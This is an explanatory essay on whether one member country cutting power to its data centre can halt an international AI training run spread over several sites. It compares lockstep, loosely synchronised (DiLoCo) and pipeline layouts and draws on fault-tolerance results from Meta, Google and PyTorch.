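# Whether one site withdrawing can halt a geographically distributed training run

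## What does each site do in a training run spread over several countries?

A geographically distributed training run uses chips in several distant data centres to train one AI model. Technology companies already do this within a single country, mostly because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. Some proposals for international AI projects would spread the chips across several countries, partly so that no single government could easily take over the project. For example, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would put half of the data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that partner countries pool their pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

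Suppose one member country wants to stop a shared training run because its government thinks the model is dangerous, but its partners disagree. It can withdraw its own chips by cutting the power to the data centre on its soil and unplugging the fibre-optic cables. Whether the chips in the other countries also stop depends on what each group of chips was contributing, which varies greatly between training designs.

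Suppose four countries each have one site, meaning a data centre or a cluster of nearby ones, under their physical control. Sites A, B, C and D have 25,000 chips each, which gives the project 100,000. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly that scale for Meta's Llama 4 models. Site D's government wants to withdraw from the project.

### From a batch of text to new weights

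Current AI models consist mostly of weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. Training starts from more or less random weights and improves them in a long series of small steps. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) outlines each step as a forward pass, a measurement of the error and a backward pass.

In the example, a step begins with a batch of 4,000 passages of text. The chips run the passages through the model, which yields a guess at each next word. They compare the guesses with the words that actually follow and boil the errors down to one number, the loss. Then they work backwards through the model and calculate, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. The resulting list, one slope per weight, is the gradient. Finally the chips move every weight a little way in the direction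 that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. After the update the next batch comes in.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into new weights. A common one, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, so that a single unusual batch does not change the weights too much. To continue a run exactly where it left off, one therefore needs the full training state, which consists of the weights, these averages and a record of how far the run has got through the data. The weights alone are enough to use the model, but not to continue the run exactly.

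All this is divided among many chips partly because one chip has too little memory. The largest models have on the order of a trillion weights. Storing each weight and its two averages takes three trillion numbers, or about 12 terabytes at four bytes each. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 150 of them just to store the training state. Dividing the work also saves time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical future run on 3.7 million chips that lasts 100 days; one of those chips would need about a million years to do the same work.

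### Three ways to use four sites

Developers can divide the data, the model, or both. If they divide the data, they need several replicas. A replica is a group of chips that together hold one complete copy of the model and train it on their own share of the data.

In **lockstep training**, each of the four sites has a replica and takes 1,000 of the 4,000 passages. Each computes a gradient from its own passages. The sites then exchange these gradients and average them:

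gradient = (gradient A + gradient B + gradient C + gradient D) / 4

All four apply the same update, so they start the next step with identical weights. If the sites differ in size, the operator hands out passages in proportion and weights the average to match. One slow part leaves all the other chips idle, as Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The sites also have to exchange a lot of data. In Epoch AI's hypothetical run, a step takes about five seconds, the exchange has to fit into a quarter of a second, and each link between neighbouring sites must carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, one of the cables under the Atlantic. Epoch AI assumed a far larger model than any whose size is public, but the comparison gives some idea of how much network capacity lockstep training between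 continents would need.

A site may hold only part of the model's weights even when the training data is divided between sites. Meta divides the data between buildings, and to save memory it has each chip store only a slice of the weights and fetch the rest from other chips just before it needs them. Li and colleagues report that some of this fetching runs over the links between buildings, so a single building does not necessarily hold the whole model. They also discuss a hybrid in which each building keeps a full set of slices and sends only gradients to the others, which reduces traffic between buildings. If D withdraws from a run that uses the hybrid, A, B and C still have the whole model in memory, whereas without the hybrid, part of the model may have been stored only on D's chips.

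**Loosely synchronised training** also gives each site a replica, but lets it work alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Site D starts from the shared weights, trains on its own share of the data for, say, 24 steps, and works out how far its weights have moved. The other sites do the same. A coordinator averages the four movements, uses the average to update the shared weights, and sends these back to the sites. The coordinator is the software, and the machines it runs on, that keeps track of which sites are taking part and merges their results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Google that cuts the model into 24 fragments and merges one fragment per step, so that traffic flows evenly instead of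 in bursts.

The looser method sends much less data between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation with eight data centres in which lockstep training required 198 gigabits per second and the looser method 0.84. But the sites no longer hold identical copies of the training state. Each site has its own running averages and slightly different weights. The coordinator holds the agreed weights and also keeps a running average of its own, because it applies a second optimizer to the merged weight changes.

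The third possibility is to **divide the model itself**. A large model is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the layer before. If the example model has 80 layers, A can hold layers 1 to 20, B 21 to 40, C 41 to 60 and D 61 to 80. Text enters at A, each site passes its results to the next, and D produces the guesses and calculates the loss. The backward pass then runs from D back to A. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism. They cut each batch into small portions so that A can start on the next portion while B works on the previous one. Each site stores the weights and running averages only for its own layers.

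Operators choose between these layouts for speed, and the best choice depends on the model. Li and colleagues found that replicas suit dense models, which use all their weights on every word. Mixture-of-experts models use only a few of many sub-networks ("experts") for each word. As the number of experts grows, replicas have to exchange more gradients, and dividing the layers between buildings becomes the better option. An engineer who switches from one kind of model to the other may therefore change how much of the model is held in each country, without intending any political effect. Operators can also mix the layouts. For example, A and B could share one replica and C and D another, in which case D's departure would break one copy and leave the other whole.

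### Why developers spread runs, and how far they have gone

Electricity is the main reason to spread a training run over many sites. Epoch AI expects the largest training clusters to need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, but it found no gas-fired power plant in the United States that could spare more than about 800 megawatts. A new grid connection of 200 megawatts or more takes over 55 months to process. Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run therefore uses 23 sites connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and it estimates that the network would cost less than 1% as much as building the data centres. Microsoft cites both land and power as reasons for putting its second training site in Atlanta, far from the first in Wisconsin. Chip supply is also a reason because, as Douillard points out, new generations of chips do not reach every location at once, and an operator that can combine old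 and new chips in different places has more to train with.

Every long link between sites is another thing that can fail, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus for as long as they can get enough power for one.

Training one model across several sites is well established over short distances. *Multicluster training*, a technical note, reports that Google trained its first Gemini model this way. Each group of 4,096 chips held one replica of the model, and the groups worked in lockstep. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Meta's runs on 100,000 chips span buildings no more than a few tens of kilometres apart, but Li and colleagues write that power and grid limits are now pushing the company towards regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart. Nvidia has tested lockstep training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres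 1,000 kilometres apart. In late 2025 Microsoft connected its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites by dedicated fibre to work on the same job.

Loosely synchronised training is at an earlier stage. In 2026 Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, close to what ordinary connections between data centres provide. That model is far smaller than the trillion-parameter ones. Reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model improves by trial and error, needs less traffic between chips than pre-training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the growing importance of reinforcement learning may push companies further towards spreading their work across sites.

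None of these accounts describes a frontier run that crossed a national border under one operator. Volunteers and start-ups have carried out runs across borders, including INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on chips on different continents that communicated at normal internet speeds. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training "distributed" when a central entity coordinates all the sites, and "decentralised" when it draws on many independent contributors with no such centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) makes much the same distinction but uses "decentralized" for both. An international project with a common management is distributed in this sense, even though its sites answer to different governments. Its management decides which sites take part, where the saved copies go and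 what happens when a member drops out. In a decentralised run nobody has that authority, and the network can replace a lost participant with a newcomer that fetches what it needs from the others.

### What counts as a halt, and what gives a site a veto

When D's government withdraws D from the run, the run may pause, with A, B and C idle for some minutes or hours while their operators or software deal with the loss, and then resume. It may slow down. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, work that would have taken another 90 days takes 120 days on the remaining 75,000 chips. The run may also produce a worse model, for instance because D had text in its national language that nobody else has. Or the run may halt, meaning that no training takes place for as long as D stays out.

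D's withdrawal causes a halt if the other sites cannot resume the run without D, and a pause if they can, even if resuming takes a month of repairs. A government may still find the threat of a month's delay, a slower run or a poorer model useful in a negotiation, but its partners can decide to accept any of these and carry on, which they could not do after a halt.

Site D has a veto if it can halt the run alone. It can do this only if sites A, B and C together lack something the run needs. None of the three has to be able to continue the run on its own.

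| What the run needs | A, B and C have it if | D can withhold it if |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | their 75,000 chips have enough memory for the model and its running averages | the model fits only on all four sites |
| Training state | they hold all of it between them, in memory or in a saved copy | some of it exists only at D and they cannot rebuild it |
| Data | they have the remaining text, or enough other text | the text they cannot do without is only at D |
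| Coordination | the coordinator runs outside D, or they can start a new one | it runs at D and they cannot replace it |
| Authorisation | their own keys and permissions are enough | their chips or files will not work without D's key |

The layout determines where the training state is held and how much memory the chips left after a site withdraws need to hold it. It leaves other choices open. An operator can store the training text at one site or at four, run the coordinator almost anywhere, and lock the chips with one country's key or with several. Spare chips may also exist outside the run. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's linked sites as one elastic system in which it can move work between sites.

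In lockstep training with a full copy at each site, A, B and C have the same weights and running averages that D had after the last completed step. Whether the run continues depends on what their software does when D's gradient fails to arrive, and on whether people can restart the run without D if the software can't continue. Under loose synchronisation, the three sites also have complete copies, each slightly different, but they lose D's updates since the last exchange. Whether the run continues then depends on the coordinator, because it holds the agreed weights and a running average that no site needs for its own steps.

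If the model is divided among the sites and D withdraws, A, B and C are left with layers 1 to 60. Without the last 20 layers, the model can't make predictions, so there is no loss or gradient to compute and the remaining 75,000 chips have no work to do. To continue, the three sites need a copy of D's layers stored outside D. They also need a third more memory to hold the model, because each site would have 26 or 27 layers instead of 20.

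## Does a run in lockstep stop when a site goes dark?

Suppose the four sites train in lockstep, each with a complete copy of the model, and D's government cuts the power in the middle of a step. A, B and C lose none of the training state, but ordinary training software can't finish the step without D's gradient, so the run stops at first. Whether it restarts within seconds, minutes or hours depends on the recovery software, which companies have put a lot of work into because chips often fail in normal operation.

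### The first minutes after the power cut

Chips combine their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce. In a common version, they form a ring. Each chip sends some of its numbers to its neighbour, which adds its own and passes the sums on, until the totals have reached every chip. When one chip loses power, its neighbour waits for its numbers, the next chip waits for that neighbour, and eventually the whole ring stops. A machine without power can't report that it has failed, so the next machine may be unable to distinguish it from a slow one. Training software therefore has a timeout, a set number of seconds after which it treats an unfinished exchange as broken.

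In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) tested this on eight GPUs, the chips most AI developers use. They killed the program on one GPU and gave the others no recovery software. In every lockstep design they tried, the surviving GPUs hung for about ten minutes and then the job crashed. Ten minutes is the default timeout in PyTorch, a widely used training toolkit. When they set the timeout for a ring to 120 or 30 seconds, the surviving GPUs detected the failure after that long. If an operator sets the timeout too short, a step that is merely slow will crash the run.

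Another test on the same hardware used a less strict rule. A central server collected gradients from seven GPUs and averaged whichever ones arrived within five seconds. After one of the seven was killed, the server dropped it in just over five seconds, and the other six finished all 1,500 steps. Total speed fell by 14%, about what you would expect from losing one GPU in seven. The remaining GPUs in the other tests had stopped only because their software required a response from every GPU, and programmers can change that requirement.

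Aljbab and Barrak say that the crashed runs halt, which is fair for runs with no means of recovery, but real operators restart crashed runs. A scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs, stops what is left of the run, finds healthy machines to replace the broken ones and relaunches the training program on every machine. Each chip then loads its part of the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and the run repeats the steps it had taken since that save. AMD's *Fault tolerance and elastic training*, a guide to the chipmaker's training software, describes checkpoints as the foundation of all recovery.

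Restarting is harder when a whole site leaves. Operators keep a few spare machines for ordinary breakdowns, but hardly anyone keeps 25,000 spare chips. If the job's settings still require 100,000 chips, the scheduler cannot start it until an engineer changes the settings to 75,000 and decides what to do with the text that D was going to process. The recovery times that companies publish are for much smaller failures, so the first restart without D would probably take longer. It would still be only a pause, because A, B and C have the chips and the weights and need only edit the configuration to resume.

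D would also have to cut more than a cable or two. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Sur and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks of OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters, which spread each transfer over many paths and route around broken ones. Training jobs there continue through many network failures that would once have interrupted them, but alternative paths don't help if the chips at the far end are off.

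### Why restarting became too slow

Stopping the whole run and restarting it works well for runs of moderate size. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a recurring job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. The job failed often, mostly because of hardware faults such as faulty memory, but still spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training.

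At 100,000 GPUs the method works badly. Meta estimates that something in a run of that size fails every 18 minutes, and that a restart takes up to 10 minutes even after a lot of engineering effort to speed it up. That leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18:

effective training time = (18 − 10) / 18 = 44%

More chips mean more failures, and they also make each restart slower. Setting up connections between the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding a replacement for a broken GPU could take up to five minutes if Meta handed all the machines back to its internal cloud and requested them again, so it now keeps some spares ready. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software has to compile code and load the first batches of data.

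The 18-minute figure may be pessimistic. According to PyTorch (2025), Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 419 times in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, or roughly once every three hours. If failures grew in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every half hour, and the effective training time would be 67% instead of 44%. Even then, a third of an expensive cluster's time would be wasted, so companies have a strong commercial reason to build software that keeps training when a large group of chips disappears. The same software would let an international project keep training when a member withdraws.

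### How Meta's system carries on without a replica

When a single GPU breaks, Meta's solution, FT-HSDP, takes that GPU's entire replica out of the run and rebuilds it while the other replicas continue. Each replica consists of thousands of GPUs, which Meta keeps in one building or one zone of a building because a message to another building takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. Only the gradient exchange crosses between buildings.

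When a run is split into many small replicas, each failure removes little capacity, but every replica has to store the whole training state, so small replicas run short of memory. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas as a compromise.

Suppose the four-site project uses this system and D loses power during step 500. Before the step began, a leader in every replica had reported the replica's step number to a consensus service, a program that maintains one agreed list of the healthy replicas. (If that service ran only at D, it would lose power too.) Meta tested the service by simulating a run of 100,000 GPUs on ordinary processors. An early version took 9 seconds to determine which replicas were healthy, nearly half the length of a training step, and the engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds.

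With D gone, the gradient exchange for step 500 hangs, as it would in any lockstep run. Meta's timeout is 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step. When it expires, the leader of each surviving replica checks whether all the GPUs in that replica have received the complete combined gradient. If they have, they apply it and move on to step 501. If even one has not, they all discard what they received and repeat step 500. Repeating the step is safe because no GPU changes its weights until the check is complete.

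A replica at A may have received everything just before the power failed, while those at B and C did not. If so, the replica at A continues, and the ones at B and C copy its newer state. An ordinary lockstep system would avoid the mismatch by returning every replica to the last checkpoint.

The remaining members also need a new ring without D. NCCL, the standard communication library for Nvidia's GPUs, requires a fixed list of members from the start, and rebuilding all its connections takes minutes at this scale. Meta wrote its own version of the gradient exchange, in which each server's CPU manages the connections and the GPUs only move and add the numbers. The CPUs can drop a failed neighbour and connect to a new one within a few seconds. In tests with up to 16 participants, Meta's version was about as fast as NCCL's.

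If D comes back, it has to catch up with sites that have kept training in the meantime. Say they are about to start step 800. D's replicas fetch the training state as it stood after step 799 from a surviving replica, and they do so while the others are working on step 800. Since D has not processed any text for that step, it contributes a gradient of zeros:

combined gradient = gradient A + gradient B + gradient C + 0

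All four sites then apply the same combined gradient to the same weights, so D ends step 800 in the same state as the others and takes part in step 801 as normal. No site has to wait, as long as the copying takes less time than a step. But D can return only if another site sends it the current state, so the other sites can keep it out by refusing.

The system handles a replica that never returns less well. Meta wanted to train on each batch of data exactly once, so a failed replica resumes its own data where it left off. If D never returns, its remaining batches go unused until the operator assigns them to the other sites. Salpekar and colleagues mention that the batches can be reshuffled after a failure. So far they have not found it a severe problem when a replica falls behind on its data, because one replica rarely fails much more often than the others.

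### What happened when Meta killed a replica

Meta tested the system once at full size, on 98,000 H100 GPUs in four buildings. It divided them into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each to train a dense model with several trillion weights on text and images, and engineers shut down one replica during training.

The whole run stalled for about three minutes and continued with the other 11. Each remaining GPU worked as fast as before, at about 450 trillion operations per second, so the run lost only the twelfth of its capacity that the dead replica had supplied. The engineers had expected about half the delay, and traced the rest to two problems:

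| Part of the stall | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the timeout | 60 seconds |
| Rebuilding the gradient exchange | a few seconds |
| Repeating the failed step | 20 seconds |
| A device for smoothing power use | 45 seconds |
| A software bug | 45 seconds |

The power smoother prevents abrupt changes in electricity consumption, such as the drop when 98,000 GPUs go idle at once. Meta has since fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the delay from the smoother. It expects a stall of about 1.5 minutes next time, but hasn't repeated the test because that would require nearly 100,000 GPUs.

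When the killed replica returned, the run stalled again, for about 100 seconds. Part of the delay came from the slow first step after a restart. The system may also have waited briefly for the returning replica instead of doing another step without it.

Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the new system would raise the effective training time at this scale from 44% to 80%. Out of every 18 minutes, the run would stall for 3, train with 11 of its 12 replicas for the 7 minutes that the repair still takes, and train with all 12 for the remaining 8:

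effective training time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The paper's formula has 11/18, which would give 68%, where it should have 11/12. The stated result of 80% is correct under the paper's assumptions, but it leaves out the 100 seconds lost when the replica returns. Including them lowers the figure to about 71%, still far better than 44%.

When a site leaves for good, the run stalls once and then continues more slowly. In this respect the test is encouraging for A, B and C, and its scale is close to the example's, since three of Meta's replicas contain 24,576 GPUs and D has 25,000. But Meta killed only one replica. If it had spread the 12 replicas evenly over the four buildings, losing a building would have meant losing three at once, and nobody has published a test of that at full scale.

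Nothing in the design limits it to one loss at a time. The timeout and the check within each replica work the same way however many replicas are lost, and the remaining replicas would form a ring of nine instead of eleven. But a planned test with one replica revealed two delays that the engineers had not foreseen, and suddenly losing a quarter of the cluster could well reveal more. Meta's buildings are also close together and share one fast network. Sites in different countries would need links with enormous bandwidth to train in lockstep at all, and each round of the ring would take longer.

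### Does the missing replica harm the model?

A run that loses a quarter of its replicas processes a quarter less text in each step. The gradient then comes from a smaller sample and contains more random noise. Developers choose the learning rate to suit a certain amount of noise, so a sudden increase might make training unstable or leave the finished model slightly worse.

Meta tested this on 256 GPUs because training several giant models for comparison would have been too expensive. The team trained mixture-of-experts models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model had 16 experts and used 3 billion weights for each token. After the first 200 billion tokens, the team began removing replicas. In the harshest version, they removed three at a time for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps, so replicas were missing for most of the remaining training. At the pace of Meta's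 full-scale run, 4,000 steps would take about 22 hours.

They tracked training loss and the results on four other sets of text covering coding, reasoning, mathematics and general writing. Over the whole run, they found no distinguishable difference between the models that had lost replicas and the one that had not. Over shorter stretches, the loss fluctuated more, especially with three replicas missing, but eventually returned to the same level. The comparison is between models trained on equal amounts of text, which an interrupted run takes longer to process.

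The team also tried lowering the learning rate while replicas were missing. Reducing it in proportion to the number of replicas worked less well in general than using the square root:

adjusted learning rate = normal learning rate × √(healthy replicas / all replicas)

If D takes away a quarter of the replicas, A, B and C would multiply the learning rate by the square root of 3/4, or about 0.87, which lowers it by 13%. A proportional adjustment would lower it by 25%. The square root matches how random noise shrinks as a sample grows, and in the tests it smoothed out much of the fluctuation. The models also recovered without any adjustment, so changing the learning rate seems more convenient than necessary.

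The results probably apply to D's departure, but the test models were hundreds of times smaller than the trillion-weight model in the full-scale test, and of a different type. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating from small runs is questionable, but point out that almost every developer chooses its training settings this way, and that it has worked well for Meta. The replicas in the tests also came back after a while, whereas a permanent loss would leave the run with smaller batches until the end, unless the remaining sites processed more text per step. They can do that, but each step would take longer.

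### Google's and PyTorch's versions

Google has used a similar method for a frontier model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the model of that name, describes lockstep training across several data centres, in pods of 8,960 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. When a slice, a group of TPUs that work together, breaks down, the system automatically continues with the remaining slices. The switch takes tens of seconds, whereas waiting for healthy machines would take ten minutes or more. While the slice is being repaired, the run continues at about 97% of its normal speed.

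Over the entire run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining time went to these automatic switches, and the other half, about 3% of the run, went to rare cases in which the automatic recovery failed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports goodput (the share of computing time that went into useful training) of 93% for Gemini 2.5, compared with 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

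Google's evidence comes from a production run and Meta's from a single short test, but Google's concerns much smaller losses. A speed of 97% suggests that the missing slice contained about 3% of the chips, while D has 25%. On an earlier generation of TPUs, slices ranged from 64 to 2,048 chips. Dropping a whole data centre may require the same software as dropping a slice inside one, but Google has reported numbers only for dropping a slice.

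Smaller developers don't have to write such a system themselves, because PyTorch's developers offer a free package, torchft, that does much the same as FT-HSDP. According to its page on PyPI, a public software catalogue, a coordinator called the Lighthouse checks at every step which replicas are still sending signals. A replica that drops out can later copy the current state from a healthy one.

PyTorch tested the package on 240 H100s that were training a model with 32 billion weights. The team caused 100 failures, one every three minutes, by crashing programs, freezing them or removing whole machines. On average, a crashed program was back after 90 seconds and a lost machine after 2.5 minutes, while the healthy replicas went on training. Recovery was 60% faster than restarting the entire job each time. The failures were far more frequent than a real cluster would produce, but each affected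 only a small part of the run.

*Resilient Large-Scale Training* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of torchft on a small cluster of 32 AMD GPUs, which trained a model with 8 billion weights in two replicas. One replica failed around step 247. The logs show the other reconnecting as the only member of its group and completing steps 248 and 249. The failed replica then returned, loaded the current state from the survivor in 0.56 seconds and resumed training. The run had briefly lost half of its replicas, a larger share than D's quarter. AMD's platform can also take GPUs from less important jobs to replace a lost replica, so if A, B and C had enough other chips, they could bring the run back to full size without D.

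Lee, Chen and colleagues designed *SPARe*, a method for runs with more than 100,000 GPUs, to avoid even the gap in the data. It assigns the same portions of text to more than one group of chips and reorders the work when machines fail, so that the gradient exchange can go ahead. The duplication requires some extra computing.

The Lighthouse has a setting for the quorum, the minimum number of replicas that must take part before the run proceeds. In the AMD test it was one, which is why a single replica could train alone. If the four-site project had one replica per site and set the quorum to four, A, B and C would stop when D left, and would wait for it to return. But the quorum is set in the command that starts the Lighthouse, so whoever runs the Lighthouse can restart it with a quorum of three.

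## What changes if the sites exchange results only now and then?

In lockstep training, D's departure interrupts A, B and C for at least a few seconds, because none of them can finish a step without the combined gradient. Sites that exchange results only now and then depend on one another much less often. In Google's newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, the other sites never wait for D, so its departure need not interrupt them.

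### Hundreds of steps treated as one

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the basic method. If M sites start a round with the same shared weights θ, train alone for H steps and finish with weights θ₁ to θ_M, the average change is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

Like a gradient, Δ points away from the improvement, because it is the old weights minus the new ones. A second, "outer" optimizer can therefore treat it as a gradient:

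new θ = outer optimizer (θ, Δ)

If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ, the new shared weights would be the plain average of the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total of recent changes and moves the weights further in directions where successive rounds change them the same way. With H = 1 and simple optimizers, the method is the same as lockstep training.

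In the main experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model with 150 million weights and exchanged results every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, was 15.02. Lockstep training on the same amount of text reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Exchanging results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

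The original version still needed every site at the end of each round, because the average has one term per site. If D lost power at step 300 of 500, A, B and C would finish their remaining 200 steps and then wait indefinitely for D's weights. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments to spread out the traffic, but it also keeps the sites synchronized.

The waiting was a software choice, since training can tolerate missing results. Douillard and colleagues tested a setup in which each site's result had a 50% chance of being lost at the end of every round. A site whose result was lost continued training from its own weights. Even when the sites had very different kinds of text, perplexity was only 2.1% higher than with perfect communication.

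### A coordinator that goes ahead without everyone

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a method that removes the wait. Google calls each independent group of chips a learner. A learner has at least one complete copy of the model, and if it has several, it trains them in lockstep. In the four-site project, each site would be one learner.

A learner trains for one step, then sends the coordinator (Google's "syncer") a short report. For each of the model's 24 fragments, the report gives the number of steps and tokens the learner has processed since it last received an update of that fragment. If an updated fragment has arrived in the meantime, the learner overwrites its own copy with it. It then takes the next step without waiting for the coordinator or any other learner.

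Each fragment's turn comes every 24 steps, and the coordinator then follows this procedure:

1. Wait until at least K of the M learners have reported. K is the quorum.
2. Wait a little longer for latecomers. Google calls this the grace window.
3. Fetch the fragment from every learner that has reported.
4. Average the changes and apply the outer optimizer.
5. Send the updated fragment to all learners.

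In most of Google's tests, the coordinator needed results from only one learner before merging (K = 1). If it has to wait for all M learners (K = M), as in the original DiLoCo, site D could hold up the merging by withdrawing.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise be idle. In Google's tests, learners expect an updated fragment two steps after the coordinator starts collecting it. The time to spare is

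slack = 2 × time per step − time to reach the quorum − time to merge and send

Suppose a step takes 20 seconds, the first report arrives after 1 second, and merging and sending take 15 seconds. The slack is then 24 seconds, and the coordinator can use part of that time to wait for late reports. The learners keep training while it waits, so A, B and C would lose no computing time even if the coordinator waited in vain for D every time.

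A quorum of one works badly without this window. Google tested eight learners with a 2-billion-weight model on two generations of its chips, one 18% slower than the other, and added some random variation in speed.

| Rule for the coordinator | Goodput | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
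| Wait for one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the window, the coordinator usually merged one learner's work at a time, and the model was worse. With it, the chips were never idle and the model was about as good as when the coordinator waited for every learner.

Learners that work at different speeds should not count equally, so the coordinator gives each one a certain influence on the average:

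influence = tokens × (tokens / steps)

The first factor gives a learner more influence if it processes more text. The second gives it more influence if it processes more text per step, since a change based on larger batches is more reliable. An absent learner has an influence of zero, so the coordinator can do the same calculation as before without anyone restarting it or changing its settings.

### Four learners, one of which leaves

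Suppose the four-site project uses this system with a quorum of one, and the coordinator runs outside D. A step takes 20 seconds, and each site processes 2 million tokens per step. D's government cuts the power just before the coordinator merges a fragment. One weight in that fragment was 0.500 after the previous merge. Since then, A and B have done 24 steps, and C, which has been running slowly, has done 18.

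| Site | Steps | Tokens (millions) | Influence | Value of the weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 48 | 96 | 0.488 | 0.012 |
| B | 24 | 48 | 96 | 0.492 | 0.008 |
| C | 18 | 36 | 72 | 0.490 | 0.010 |
| D | no report | no report | 0 | unknown | unknown |

The coordinator hears from A, B and C, which is more than enough for the quorum, and calculates

average change = (96 × 0.012 + 96 × 0.008 + 72 × 0.010) / (96 + 96 + 72) = 0.010

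If the outer optimizer simply subtracts this, the new shared value is 0.490. The three sites receive it while working on later steps, without having stopped.

An influence of zero removes D from both the top and the bottom of the fraction. If the coordinator had treated D as a normal learner with unchanged weights, the average would have been about 0.007, and the shared model would have moved more slowly while D was away.

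The run loses the work D had done but not yet handed over. Because the coordinator merges one fragment per step, some of D's fragments had been merged just before the power failed and others nearly 24 steps earlier. On average, the run loses about 12 steps of D's work, or four minutes. Everything D contributed before that is already in the shared weights, and D cannot remove it.

A drawback of plain averaging is that the size of the merged change depends on the number of learners. Google found that the changes from different learners point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out. If each change has length R, the average of M of them has a length of about R/√M, which is 0.50 R for four learners and 0.58 R for three. The shared model would therefore move about 15% further in each merge once D left.

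Google avoids this for most of the model by averaging the lengths and the directions separately and then multiplying the two averages. The result has about the same length however many learners take part. Google still uses plain averaging for the embedding, the part of the model that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Separate averaging was meant to avoid retuning the outer optimizer for each number of learners, but it should also soften the effect of a learner leaving mid-run.

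D can return later without stopping the others. Its learner connects to the coordinator, records the time stamp on the first fragment it receives, and requests a copy of another learner's weights and running averages. While the copy is arriving, D saves the updates that the coordinator sends, then applies them once the copy is complete. This has to finish within 24 steps so that D's state is not too old. As in Meta's lockstep system, D can return only if another site sends it the current state.

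### What the simulated failures showed

Google tested the design with what engineers call chaos engineering, which means causing failures on purpose. Its team wrote a simulator that produced detailed logs of imaginary breakdowns among up to 2.4 million chips. It then trained real models on a cluster of thousands of chips, whose learners lost capacity and recovered at the steps given in the log. The simulator assumed that each chip fails once a year on average. For 1.2 million chips, this means

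time between failures = 1 year / 1.2 million = 26 seconds

Each failure removes the whole slice containing the broken chip, and the affected learner takes tens of seconds to reconfigure without it. In a lockstep run, all the other chips wait during that time, but with eight learners, seven-eighths of the chips keep training.

| Design | Goodput, 150,000 chips | Goodput, 1.2 million chips | Share of time with any training, 1.2 million chips |
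|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep, cannot run with fewer slices | 72% | 27% | 27% |
| Lockstep, continues with fewer slices | 88% | 58% | 59% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 90% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 82% | 99% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 100% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 100% |

In Google's announcement, Douillard compares 88% goodput for the new method with 27% for conventional training. The 27% is for lockstep training that can't continue with fewer slices. Google's software for Gemini 2.5 can continue with fewer, and lockstep training of that kind reached 58% in the simulation. Compared with the best existing method, the new one therefore raises goodput from 58% to 88%, at a scale far beyond any known training run. With 150,000 chips, which is closer to the size of the four-site project, four learners would raise goodput from 88% to 96%.

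As a rule of thumb, a run with M learners has about the same goodput as a lockstep run with 1/M as many chips. For example, eight learners sharing 1.2 million chips reach 88% goodput, the same as a lockstep run on 150,000 chips.

High goodput would be worth little if the model came out worse. Google trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, once for each of the following conditions, and averaged its scores on seven text tests and seven image tests:

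| Simulated failures | Lockstep, text | Lockstep, images | 8 learners, text | 8 learners, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 58.7 | 69.8 | 58.8 |
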